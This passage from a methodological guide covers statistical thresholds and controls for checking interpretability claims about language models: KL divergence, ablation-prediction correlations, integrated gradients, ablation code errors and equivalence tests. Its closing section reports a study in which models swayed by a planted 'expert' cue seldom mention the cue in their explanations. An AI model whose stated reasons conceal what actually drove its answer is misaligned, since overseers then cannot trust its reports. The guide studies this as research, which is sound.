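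These values are useful as a rough guide, but not as thresholds. Kishino and colleagues estimated them indirectly, from how the log-likelihoods of 10,000 texts varied between models. The same method gave a median distance of 0.44 bits per byte between popular models and their 8-bit versions, four times the distance between the Pythia seeds. This is surprising because people usually regard 8-bit compression as a minor change. A team would do better to compute the distance between seeds directly, on its own task.

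A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, reports that removing the least effective 70% of a model's "virtual weights", the effective connections between its features, increased the loss by only 0.01 nats. This suggests one practical reference point for the largest change that would not matter. However, KL divergence can grow even when the loss stays the same, because a model's predictions can improve on some tokens and worsen on others.

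Rounding error limits how low the threshold can be. When two distributions are close, the usual formulas for KL subtract nearly equal numbers, and the rounding error can be as large as the result. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the formulas in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. With one formula, the error reached 100% for divergences below about 0.0004 nats in 16-bit arithmetic and below about 0.00000004 nats in 32-bit arithmetic. A threshold of 0.0001 nats is therefore risky in 16-bit arithmetic. Many results were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and the standard advice to replace them with zero only hides the problem. The errors affected 19% to 59% of the scores for individual connections in GPT-2 circuits. Yang and colleagues recommend computing the divergence directly from the logits,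 with a formula that avoids the subtraction.

### The reason given for 0.0001

McCann's paper justifies the threshold of 0.0001 nats by saying that, at this level, doubling a test set of 10,000 sequences reveals no new disagreements, but the threshold does not guarantee this. Training sequences have 2 to 62 tokens, so 10,000 of them contain about 320,000 positions and 960,000 outputs. An average of 0.0001 nats per output allows a total of 96 nats. The divergence is computed against the correct answers, so each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 nats, because the right answer can then have at most half of the probability. A model could therefore pass B with up to 138 wrong answers, and another 10,000 sequences could contain as many again. Conversely, a model that always gave the right answer a probability of 60% would never disagree, yet it would average 0.51 nats, about 5,000 times the threshold.

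The trained model did make mistakes. Its depth accuracy was 99.99%, or about 32 wrong depths in 10,000 sequences, so a larger test set would reveal more. McCann also places a divergence of 0.0001 within the "noise floor" of the model's softmax, but a softmax is deterministic and adds no noise. The decoy doesn't justify the number either. It could not distinguish neighbouring depths, and guessing between two depths should produce a divergence of about 0.23 nats on average over the three outputs, close to the 0.226 that McCann measured. Any threshold between roughly 0.0003 and 0.2 would have separated the decoy from the real model.

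Still, 0.0001 is a sensible value for this task. It limits the average shift in any probability to 0.7 percentage points, and it lies within the range of 0.00002 to 0.0002 that McCann found between seeds. The task also has exactly one correct answer at each position, so a complete explanation should come very close to it.

In natural language, however, many continuations of a sentence are reasonable, and two training runs distribute probability among them differently. If the estimate of 0.28 nats per token is even roughly right, a threshold of 0.0001 would require a circuit to match its model thousands of times more closely than a second training run does. No language-model circuit discussed here comes close to that. The strict threshold could still make sense for a narrow behaviour with one correct answer, such as closing a bracket in code, if the explanation is meant to be complete.

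### Values found in practice

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports KL divergence alongside accuracy for four tasks on eight models of up to 4 billion parameters. The method removes connections step by step and, after each cut, trains a small add-on to the model's weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original outputs. It accepts a cut if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and general language ability declines little. This test does not use KL, so the reported KL values show how far circuits that pass an accuracy threshold can diverge from the full model.

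| Task | Median KL (nats) | Circuit accuracy | Original model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.048 | 97.8% | 99.6% |
| Copying from a repeated pattern | 0.081 | 95.1% | 96.5% |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.089 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.254 | 77.7% | 76.4% |

On the agreement task, the circuits were slightly more accurate than the original models but had by far the highest KL divergence. Removing components that push a mediocre model toward wrong answers can improve its accuracy, but the change in its outputs still raises the KL divergence. All 24 agreement runs met the accuracy tolerance on unseen test data, while 19 of 24 copying runs did, even though the KL divergence for copying was a third as high.

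These values are KL divergences between each circuit and the adapted model, after the extra training. Against the original models, the median over all runs was 0.215 nats instead of 0.088. The original model is the relevant reference for a replication because it is the one the explanation is supposed to describe.

KL can also differ between circuits with the same accuracy. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Senthil Kumar compared a condensed circuit with one found by a standard method that doesn't change the weights. Both had an accuracy of 95%, but the condensed circuit's divergence from the original model was 0.056 nats and the other's was 0.50. The comparison favours the condensed circuit, because its training directly minimised this divergence, but it still shows how much circuits that pass the same accuracy threshold can differ.

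In an earlier version of the experiment with coarser components, a copying circuit in Qwen3-4B had a KL of 0.310 and chose the same answer as the original model on 98% of prompts. An agreement circuit in Gemma-3-4B had a similar KL, 0.361, but chose the same answer on only 74%. The difference probably comes from how close the original models' decisions were. When a model strongly prefers one candidate, its probabilities can change a lot without changing its top answer. An extreme case is the greater-than circuit that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested, which completes a range of years with a later year. On the ten inputs with the highest divergence, the KL was around 5 nats, yet the circuit's top answer matched the model's on all ten.

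The same task and model can therefore produce very different KL values. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the average KL was 5.15 nats in one study, and 0.50 and 0.056 for the two circuits in another. The studies used different circuits and different corrupted prompts, so a threshold taken from one has no clear meaning in the other. Senthil Kumar changed only one name in each prompt, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired prompts at random, so the object and the place could change as well.

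A lower KL does not always identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of candidate circuits from pretrained models, using a separate measure of how well each preserved the behaviour. KL ranked the worse circuit higher in 18% of pairs when the ablation substituted activations from other inputs, in 28% when it used averages and in 41% when it used zeros. Logit and probability differences also misranked circuits. This is a reason to require other evidence besides a low KL.

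### Target loss instead of KL

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, judged their circuits by task loss rather than KL divergence. They trained models in which most weights are zero and gave them 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a Python string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below 0.15 nats when they replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer.

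This is in effect a KL threshold with the answer key in place of the model, as B was for McCann's seed 0. It suits tasks on which the full model is almost always right, because matching the answers is then nearly the same as matching the model. It can mislead on harder tasks: if the full model has a loss of 0.3 and the circuit has a loss of 0.15, the circuit passes even though it behaves differently from the model. A researcher could avoid this by also limiting how far the circuit's loss may differ from the model's in either direction.

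The choice of target can also decide which of two models looks simpler. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared circuits for indirect object identification in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. The standard model needed fewer connections at 70% faithfulness and the same number at 80% to 85%, but at 95% it needed 16,000 while the adversarially trained model needed 2,000. Gao and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their comparison of sparse and ordinary models at target losses from 0.002 to 0.5. Across that range, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

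A more serious objection is that the search may construct a solution instead of finding the one the model uses. A February 2026 post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but also reached a low loss on a nonsense task by pruning alone. The model is unlikely to have learned a mechanism for such a task, so a low loss after pruning is weak evidence that the model uses the circuit.

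Gao and colleagues had some other evidence. Deleting the circuit's parts from the full model badly damaged its performance, which would not necessarily happen if the search had constructed the circuit. They also noticed that their circuit for nested lists averages a signal over all the preceding text, and predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The unpruned model made those errors.

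## Setting a threshold on predicted and measured ablation effects

KL divergence and target loss compare outputs, and a wrong mechanism can produce the right outputs. But an explanation also implies how the outputs should change when parts of the model are removed. If the explanation is that one attention head counts depth, removing that head should ruin the depth output, and removing a supposedly idle head should change nothing. McCann's thresholds C and Pr require a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of ablation.

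### The procedure

A researcher first lists the components to test and picks a measure of damage, usually the rise in the model's loss. The next step is to work out from the explanation how much damage each removal should do. The researcher then ablates the components one at a time, leaves the rest of the model running, and records the actual damage. Each component now has a prediction p and a measurement m, and Pearson's correlation summarises how well they agree:

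r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

Here p̄ and m̄ are the averages. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling straight line.

Predictions are hard to get because most explanations contain no numbers. If an explanation is written as a program, replicators can get them by replacing the result of one step with its average, running the program, and counting how many more answers it gets wrong. Labels give coarser predictions, but an ablation can still show them to be wrong. In the bracket model, for example, removing the head that averages the mismatch flags should damage the validity output but not the depth output. Measuring the damage to each of the three outputs separately would test McCann's labels and allow 30 predictions for the ten components instead of ten.

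### What Pearson's r ignores

The formula for r subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, so adding a constant to every prediction or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves r unchanged. Predictions that are all exactly ten times too large still give r = 1. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares quick estimates of patching effects with measured ones in two robot-control models. It takes a correlation of 0.946 in one of them as a sign that the estimates get the magnitudes right, but r cannot show that.

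One component with a very large effect can also make the correlation high by itself. In McCann's bracket model, removing a head raised the loss by between 0 and 23, and removing the depth-counting head raised it most. Suppose the other nine components have effects of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 (invented figures). An explanation correctly predicts 23 for the depth-counting head but reverses the other nine, predicting 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the last. The correlation is 0.997 over all ten components, which would pass, but −1 over the nine. McCann writes that a correlation above 0.99 means the spec has correctly identified the role of every internal pathway, but in this example eight of the ten predictions are wrong.

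The same threshold is harsh when all the effects are similar. For example, ablating each of the six Pythia layers had an effect of between 5.1 and 6.0 nats. One set of McCann's predictions was always within 0.25 nats, an error of less than 5%, but r was only 0.98, which would fail the threshold. With errors of that size, r would be above 0.999 if the effects ranged from 0 to 23 nats. A fixed threshold on r is therefore lenient for some models and harsh for others, depending on how much their components differ in importance.

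### Slope, error and rank

Three further statistics cover most of these gaps.

The slope is b in the fitted straight line, measured = a + b × predicted. If the predictions are the right size, b is close to 1 and a is close to 0.

The mean absolute error is the average gap between prediction and measurement, ignoring sign. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use it in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* as their main measure of error in estimated patching effects. They also divide the summed errors by the summed sizes of the measured effects, which gives a relative error that is easier to compare between models.

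Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of values. The largest effect gets rank 1 whether it is 2 or 23, so its size cannot dominate the correlation.

The table gives all four statistics for the two invented cases and for McCann's six Pythia layers, for which McCann tried two prediction methods.

| Predictions | Pearson's r | Slope | Relative error | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
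| All ten times too large | 1 | 0.1 | 900% | 1 |
| Largest effect right, other nine reversed | 0.997 | 1.00 | 15% | −0.45 |
| Pythia layers, integrated gradients | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.4% | 0.89 |
| Pythia layers, attribution patching | 0.05 | 0.15 | 98% | 0.31 |

Relative error is the most useful single addition, because it is small only when the predictions are close to the measurements. It can still hide errors in minor components: in the second row, it is 15% overall but 89% for the nine smaller effects, and only the rank correlation clearly shows the problem. A list of errors by component also helps. In an example on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error of a common estimation method. They also found that, on a single prompt, many components' errors had the same sign. A shared shift of this kind does not affect Pearson's r.

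Rank correlation is sensitive to the order of very small effects, which is mostly noise. Two heads in the bracket model had effects below 0.0001, and their relative order should not matter. The decision rule can exclude from the ranking any component whose measured effect is below a minimum size set in advance.

A workable rule might require a relative error of at most 10%, a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, and a rank correlation of at least 0.9 among the components above the minimum size. These figures are a matter of judgement. An explanation that only claims to identify the important components could reasonably be held to the rank correlation alone.

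Measurement noise limits how high a correlation threshold can reasonably be. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on two separate sets of 100 prompts. The two rankings of the heads had a Spearman correlation of 0.974. If each set contains independent noise of the same size, the true effects would correlate with either set at about √0.974, or 0.987. Even a perfect explanation would then probably miss a threshold of 0.99. Researchers can estimate this ceiling for their own model from pilot data and set the threshold below it.

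### Uncertainty with few components

A correlation over ten components is a rough estimate if those ten stand for a larger set. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of components. The researcher adds and subtracts the margin on the z scale and converts the ends back to correlations.

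For six components and an observed r of 0.98, as with the Pythia layers, z is 2.30 and its standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58. The 95% interval is 1.17 to 3.43 for z, which corresponds to 0.82 to 0.998 for r. The true correlation could therefore be well below the threshold or comfortably above it.

A stricter rule could require the lower confidence bound, not just the observed r, to exceed 0.99. A true correlation of 0.99 corresponds to a z of 2.65. With ten components the standard error is 0.38, and a one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, so the observed z has to reach 2.65 + 0.62 = 3.27, which is an r of about 0.997.

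| Components | Observed r needed for a lower bound of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9985 |
| 10 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 0.995 |
| 144 | 0.992 |

A less precise estimate is enough to show a clear failure. McCann's highest correlation across seeds was 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.92, which excludes 0.99.

The Fisher interval assumes that the components are a random sample from a larger population and that predictions and measurements are jointly normal. Neither assumption holds for the bracket model. Its ten components are the full set of tested parts, so there is no wider population to generalise to. A replication could use different prompts or a new training run, but the interval doesn't account for either change. The effects are also far from normally distributed, with one of 23 and many near zero. The interval is more appropriate when someone draws 50 heads at random from a model with thousands.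 For a complete set of components, it is more useful as a warning about small numbers than as a measure of uncertainty.

### Why integrated gradients cannot fail

The near-perfect correlations that McCann found within each seed follow from a theorem.

Let f(a) be the model's loss when one component outputs the activation a and the rest of the model responds normally. If ā is the component's average activation, mean ablation changes the loss by f(ā) − f(a). Attribution patching estimates this change from the slope, or gradient, at the starting point:

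estimate = ∇f(a) · (ā − a)

Integrated gradients uses the slope along the whole route from a to ā. Let g(t) be the loss after the activation has moved a fraction t of the way:

g(t) = f(a + t(ā − a))

By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g′(t) = ∇f(a + t(ā − a)) · (ā − a)

Adding up this slope from t = 0 to t = 1 gives, by the fundamental theorem of calculus,

∫₀¹ g′(t) dt = g(1) − g(0) = f(ā) − f(a)

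The left-hand side is the integrated-gradients prediction and the right-hand side is the measured ablation effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to explain predictions in terms of inputs, and they call the equality of the two sides completeness. It holds for networks made of the usual parts, including those whose functions have sharp corners.

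They also give a one-variable example of the difference between the two methods. A function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so attribution patching predicts that moving x to 0 will change nothing, but the function falls by 1. The other method averages the slope along the path from 2 to 0. The slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in x, −2, gives the correct answer of −1.

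A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, 32 in McCann's case, so the match is not quite exact. The size of the error depends somewhat on which points are used. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the slope at the middle of each step instead of at the end. Doubling the number of steps then cuts the error to about a quarter instead of a half, with no extra computation.

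The derivation does not use depth counting, bracket matching or any other part of McCann's explanation. The prediction and the measurement calculate the same quantity from the same network in two ways, so an untrained network would also pass. McCann nonetheless recommends integrated gradients as the default predictor for verifying patching effects in trained models. That is hard to justify, because integrated gradients with 32 points requires 32 forward and backward passes per component, while the ablation takes one forward pass.

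The identity is a good test of the code, because the predictions should converge on the measured effects as the number of steps increases. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe integrated gradients on one head at a time as recovering the exact patching effect. On one task in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, however, the method's error on the five most important heads was 17.3% of the range of effects with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The error did not shrink with more steps, so too few steps cannot explain it, and the two calculations presumably differed in some other way.

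The guarantee also requires moving one component at a time. A faster variant, common in circuit discovery, moves all components together from one input's activations to the other's. Zhang and Wang point out that its scores include interactions between components, so they may not match the effect of ablating any single component.

### Attribution patching as a predictor

Attribution patching, McCann's original predictor, failed on the Pythia layers as it had on the bracket model. Its predictions were between 15 and about 500 times too small, and their correlation with the measured effects was 0.05, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients.

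McCann attributes this to the slope of the loss being small and noisy near the end of training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also notes that a slope near zero gives a low score however much the activation matters. This explanation fits the bracket model well, because that model is almost certain of nearly every answer and a small change hardly affects its loss. It fits Pythia less well, because Pythia's loss on ordinary text was still 3.13 nats.

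Training cannot be the whole cause, because attribution patching works well on some parts of fully trained models. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared it with real patching on 100 prompts for indirect object identification, and found these correlations:

| Model | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.006 |
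| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.942 | 0.910 |

The third row is for a model the same size as the one on which McCann found 0.05. McCann replaced whole layers with their averages, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swapped in activations from a prompt with the two names exchanged, which is a much smaller change.

Zhang and Wang's analysis shows why the size of the change matters. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes, then the error of attribution patching is

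error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

Doubling the change therefore roughly quadruples the error. For very large changes, the remainder is no longer small and even this formula fails. Most of the curvature comes from the later parts of the network that process the changed activation. Their curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so examining a component alone can't show whether the estimate will be reliable. The result also varies between models with similar purposes. The correlation was 0.946 in the first robot-control model mentioned above but 0.089 in the second.

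A low correlation of this kind is evidence against the approximation, not the explanation, because attribution patching, like integrated gradients, computes its predictions from the model under test. Better approximations have the same limitation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' method raised the correlation for GPT-2 large's feed-forward outputs from 0.006 to 0.956, which helps researchers find important components quickly but doesn't show whether an explanation of what those components do is right. Testing the explanation requires a prediction derived from it, or from another model that, according to the explanation, has the same parts.

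### Two ways to ablate the same head

The measurements can also be wrong. Huang compared two pieces of code that were both supposed to set a single attention head's output to zero.

In GPT-2, each head in a layer produces a short list of numbers. The model joins the lists from all 12 heads end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them. To remove one head, the code has to zero its list before the mixing. The faulty version instead zeroed a slice of the same length in the mixed output. Every head contributes to that slice, so this removes part of each head's contribution without fully removing any head. Huang found the mistake while auditing existing code.

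The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Over the 72 heads of DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again shared no heads. On GPT-2 small, the two versions differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the average effect of a randomly chosen head.

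A replication with the faulty code would reject a correct explanation, and its output would not look suspicious. The plan should therefore state where in the computation the ablation happens, and the code should include tests. Huang's tests confirm that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's numbers before the projection, and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

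The replacement value needs specifying too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts different ablations on a common scale, using pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in one fact. A value of +1 leaves the component's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 replaces it with its value on the other statement. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt, so neither removes a constant amount of information.

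A swap moves the activation twice as far as the halfway setting does. If damage grows in proportion to the distance, predictions made for the halfway setting and tested with a swap would have a correlation of 1 and a slope of 2. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would miss the mismatch, and one who looked at the slope might blame the explanation for it.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that later parts of a model often counteract an important component, even when that component is intact. They saw this in 52 of the 81 later directions they tested in four models. Weakening the component's signal also weakens the counteraction, so the model loses less than the component contributed. Researchers therefore have to state whether a prediction refers to the damage when later components can respond, which ordinary ablation measures, or the damage when their activations are held fixed.

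### Floors and ceilings

An ablation can lower a model's accuracy only if the model gets some answers right to begin with. Huang also gave GPT-2 small 200 simple additions, such as 7 + 12, and it got none right. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so every head would appear to have no effect, and the correlation would be undefined because the measured effects would not vary.

The problem is milder on the word-copying task, where accuracy is 99.5%. If removing a head cuts the probability of the right word from 95% to 60%, the right word still ranks first and accuracy stays the same, but the word's log-probability falls by 0.46 nats. Huang therefore used log-probabilities throughout, and a threshold on ablation effects should normally be set in log-probabilities too.

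The plan should set a minimum level of performance for the intact model and drop any task on which the model falls short, even when effects are measured in log-probabilities. On the additions, GPT-2 small's log-probability for the right answer averaged −7.44 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.06%. Ablating a head can change this average, but the model has no working addition mechanism to explain.

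Damage can also approach an upper limit. Removing any one layer of McCann's Pythia model raised its loss from 3.13 nats to between 8.2 and 9.2, while guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Each removal severely damaged the model, which is probably why the six effects were so similar and r was so sensitive to small errors. Ablating individual heads would do less damage and leave larger relative differences for an explanation to predict.

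## Choosing controls and deciding what a pass must show

A circuit can reach a faithfulness of 0.8 for reasons unrelated to the explanation behind it. For example, it may keep so many connections that almost any choice of them would reach that score. A control is a comparison that should fail if the explanation is right. It measures how high a score such reasons can produce, and the decision rule can require the explanation to beat it.

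### Comparisons that should fail

The usual control for a circuit is a random circuit of the same size, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each of their 75 circuits ranked above all 100 of its random controls. This control is probably easy to beat. Connections drawn one at a time seldom form a path from input to output, so most random circuits could not carry out any task. *MechRL* (2026) trains agents to search for circuits and also uses random circuits of equal size as controls, because an agent rewarded for faithfulness may find a circuit that scores well without being the mechanism. It also requires that ablating the circuit destroy the behaviour and that the circuit contain the components human researchers had already identified.

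Other explanations rely on a probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's activations. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to detect tokens that a language model predicts badly. In GPT-2 small, the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the model's loss. Much of this came from the model's confidence, which can be read directly from its output. The correlation fell to 0.29 after Carmichael controlled for confidence and the size of the activations. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 on this controlled measure, so the remaining signal was real.

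A decision rule may need both a control and a threshold, because a result can beat its control and still be too small. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the probe reached 0.106 and beat all ten shuffled versions, but Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as the detection floor.

The verdict can depend on the choice of control. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent a choice before making it, required its probe to beat every baseline, with the lower end of each 95% interval above zero. The probe's accuracy was 2%, which beat a baseline at 0%, tied with one at 2%, and lost to one at 19.5%. The probe would have passed if the study had used only the weakest baseline.

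Trivial baselines are worth including even when they seem too simple to be useful. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, used an automatic search to improve the prompts and settings around a fixed language model. Two of the resulting versions raised the model's accuracy on a set of ageing-biology questions by 34 percentage points, to 54.0% and 54.5%, but always giving the same answer would have scored 53.9%.

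A control should also go through the same selection steps as the result. If a researcher reports the best of 12 layers, the control's score should also be the best of 12. Even then, comparisons between models can go wrong. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined claims that larger models develop more similar representations. Earlier work had taken the highest similarity over all pairs of layers and corrected it using randomly paired inputs. For one family of models, this correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. The best score that chance can produce rises with the number of dimensions the activations effectively use, so the correction lowered some models' scores more than others'. At a fixed middle layer, the trend kept its original sign.

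### Five tests of a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses five statistical tests to compare a circuit with its model and with random circuits. Each test starts by assuming a null hypothesis and rejects it if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true.

| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass |
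|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts | Keep the null |
| Independence | The score without the circuit is statistically unrelated to the full model's score | Keep the null |
| Minimality | Removing this connection matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant ones | Keep the null for every connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Reject the null |
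| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Reject the null |

The equivalence test uses the difference in score on each prompt, Δ = s(circuit) − s(model), where s might be the logit difference. Its null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε

with ε set to 0.1. The test considers only which of the two scores higher. A circuit that wins half the prompts by a wide margin and loses the other half by a wide margin passes, although it resembles the model on none of them.

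The independence test removes the circuit, scores what is left on every prompt, and measures whether these scores vary with the full model's. It then repeats the measurement many times with the model's scores shuffled to estimate how much association arises by chance. The test assumes that if the circuit performs the whole task, the remainder should contain no information about the task. But a remainder that solved every prompt with exactly the same score would also pass, because a constant score can't vary with the full model's.

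Testing minimality requires connections known to be irrelevant. The paper creates them by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new connections. It repeats this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the task, and compares every connection in the circuit with the irrelevant ones. Because a large circuit requires many comparisons, the paper applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of connections tested.

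For sufficiency and partial necessity, the paper drew 100 random circuits by tracing random paths from input to output until each circuit had enough connections. These circuits are harder to beat than ones made of connections drawn one at a time. To pass, the circuit being tested has to beat at least 96 of the 100. With fewer than 29 random circuits, even beating all of them would not be enough to pass.

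The paper applied the tests to six published circuits. Two belong to models compiled from RASP programs, so their true circuits are known. The others are the indirect-object circuit, the greater-than circuit, a circuit that completes Python documentation ("docstring"), and an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts won) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
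|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled models (two) | Pass, by construction | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

In the paper's own table of these results, ticks mark passes, although the caption says a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis. For these three tests, rejecting the null means failing, so anyone who relied on the caption would reverse every verdict. The text describes the circuits with ticks as passing, and the appendix confirms this, because the induction circuit has a tick for independence even though its p-value of 0.669 is too high to reject the null. The docstring circuit is "unclear" above because the main text reports that it passed minimality, while the appendix reports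 that only the induction and compiled circuits did.

The circuits did better when compared with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's connections, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than those containing 30%. All four passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model.

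In the partial necessity test for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model surprisingly did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This happened when the ablation replaced activations with those from altered prompts, but not when it replaced them with zeros. The paper concludes that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Who has to prove what

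The null hypothesis in the equivalence, independence and minimality tests is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data provide enough evidence against it. This makes passing easy in a small study. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 65% of prompts in the long run, outside the permitted band of 40% to 60%. On 50 prompts, it fails the equivalence test only if it outscores the model on at least 37 or at most 13, so it passes about 88% of the time. On 5,000 prompts, it almost never passes. With six prompts or fewer, no circuit can fail, since even outscoring the model on all six gives a p-value of 0.051.

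The remedy is to require evidence that the circuit is equivalent. The standard method, two one-sided tests, has two null hypotheses: the true win rate is 40% or less, and it is 60% or more. The circuit passes only if both tests reject their null hypotheses at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between 40% and 60%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error, and the true win rate can lie beyond only one end of that range.

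| Prompts | Original test: chance of passing with a true win rate of 65% | Two one-sided tests: same circuit | Two one-sided tests: true win rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 77% | 0.2% | 24% |
| 500 | 27% | Almost 0% | 99.5% |
| 5,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Under two one-sided tests, both good and bad circuits fail when the sample is small, so researchers have a reason to collect more data, whereas researchers who want a pass under the original test are better off collecting less.

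The equivalence failures in the paper are still convincing, because a circuit that wins 3% of prompts is clearly outside the band. The independence passes are harder to interpret. The induction circuit passed with a measured dependence of 0.001, while the greater-than circuit failed with one that rounds to 0.000. These values are not strictly comparable because they depend on the scale of the scores. However, the induction dataset had only 40 sequences, and a larger one might have turned the pass into a failure. The paper acknowledges that it did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

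Carmichael used two one-sided tests to compare a linear probe with a small neural network trained on the same activations. The margin was 0.03 on the same correlation scale as before. For each of ten models, Carmichael calculated the difference between the two probes and then tested

- μ ≤ −0.03 against μ > −0.03
- μ ≥ 0.03 against μ < 0.03

where μ is the average difference. With ten models, the 90% interval is the observed average plus or minus 1.83 × s/√10, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the average were 0.01 and s were 0.02 (invented figures), the interval would run from about −0.002 to 0.022 and the probes would count as equivalent. If s were 0.05, it would run from −0.019 to 0.039 and they would not. An ordinary test for a difference would find nothing significant in either case, and a careless reader could take both as evidence that the probes are equally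 good.

The probes passed with a margin of 0.03, which Carmichael set at twice the most that a model's score changed among its three best layers. This ties the margin to the effect of a fairly arbitrary choice of layer, but it does not establish that a difference of 0.03 is unimportant. The result also holds only for networks trained with the same settings as the linear probe. After Carmichael tuned their settings, the networks beat the linear probe in all 11 comparisons, by an average of 0.038, which is outside the margin. An equivalence claim therefore has to specify exactly which two things are equivalent.

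KL divergence cannot be negative, so a circuit can fail a KL threshold only by exceeding it, and a single test is enough. The circuit passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for its divergence is below the threshold. Tests of correlations and slopes work similarly, with a limit on one side or both.

Large samples create the opposite problem, because they can make a trivial effect statistically significant. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether language models adjust how often they decline to answer when the stated scoring rule changes. It found an effect of 0.037, with a p-value below 0.001. But it had also set bands in advance for how large an effect would matter in practice, and by those bands the effect was clearly too small.

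### A control with scrambled labels

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) shows how much a verdict can depend on the type of control. The study examined whether a language model that explains its answer draws on what caused the answer or makes up a plausible reason afterwards.

Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of cases. The cue might still have influenced the explanations internally, so Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represents which option the expert chose.

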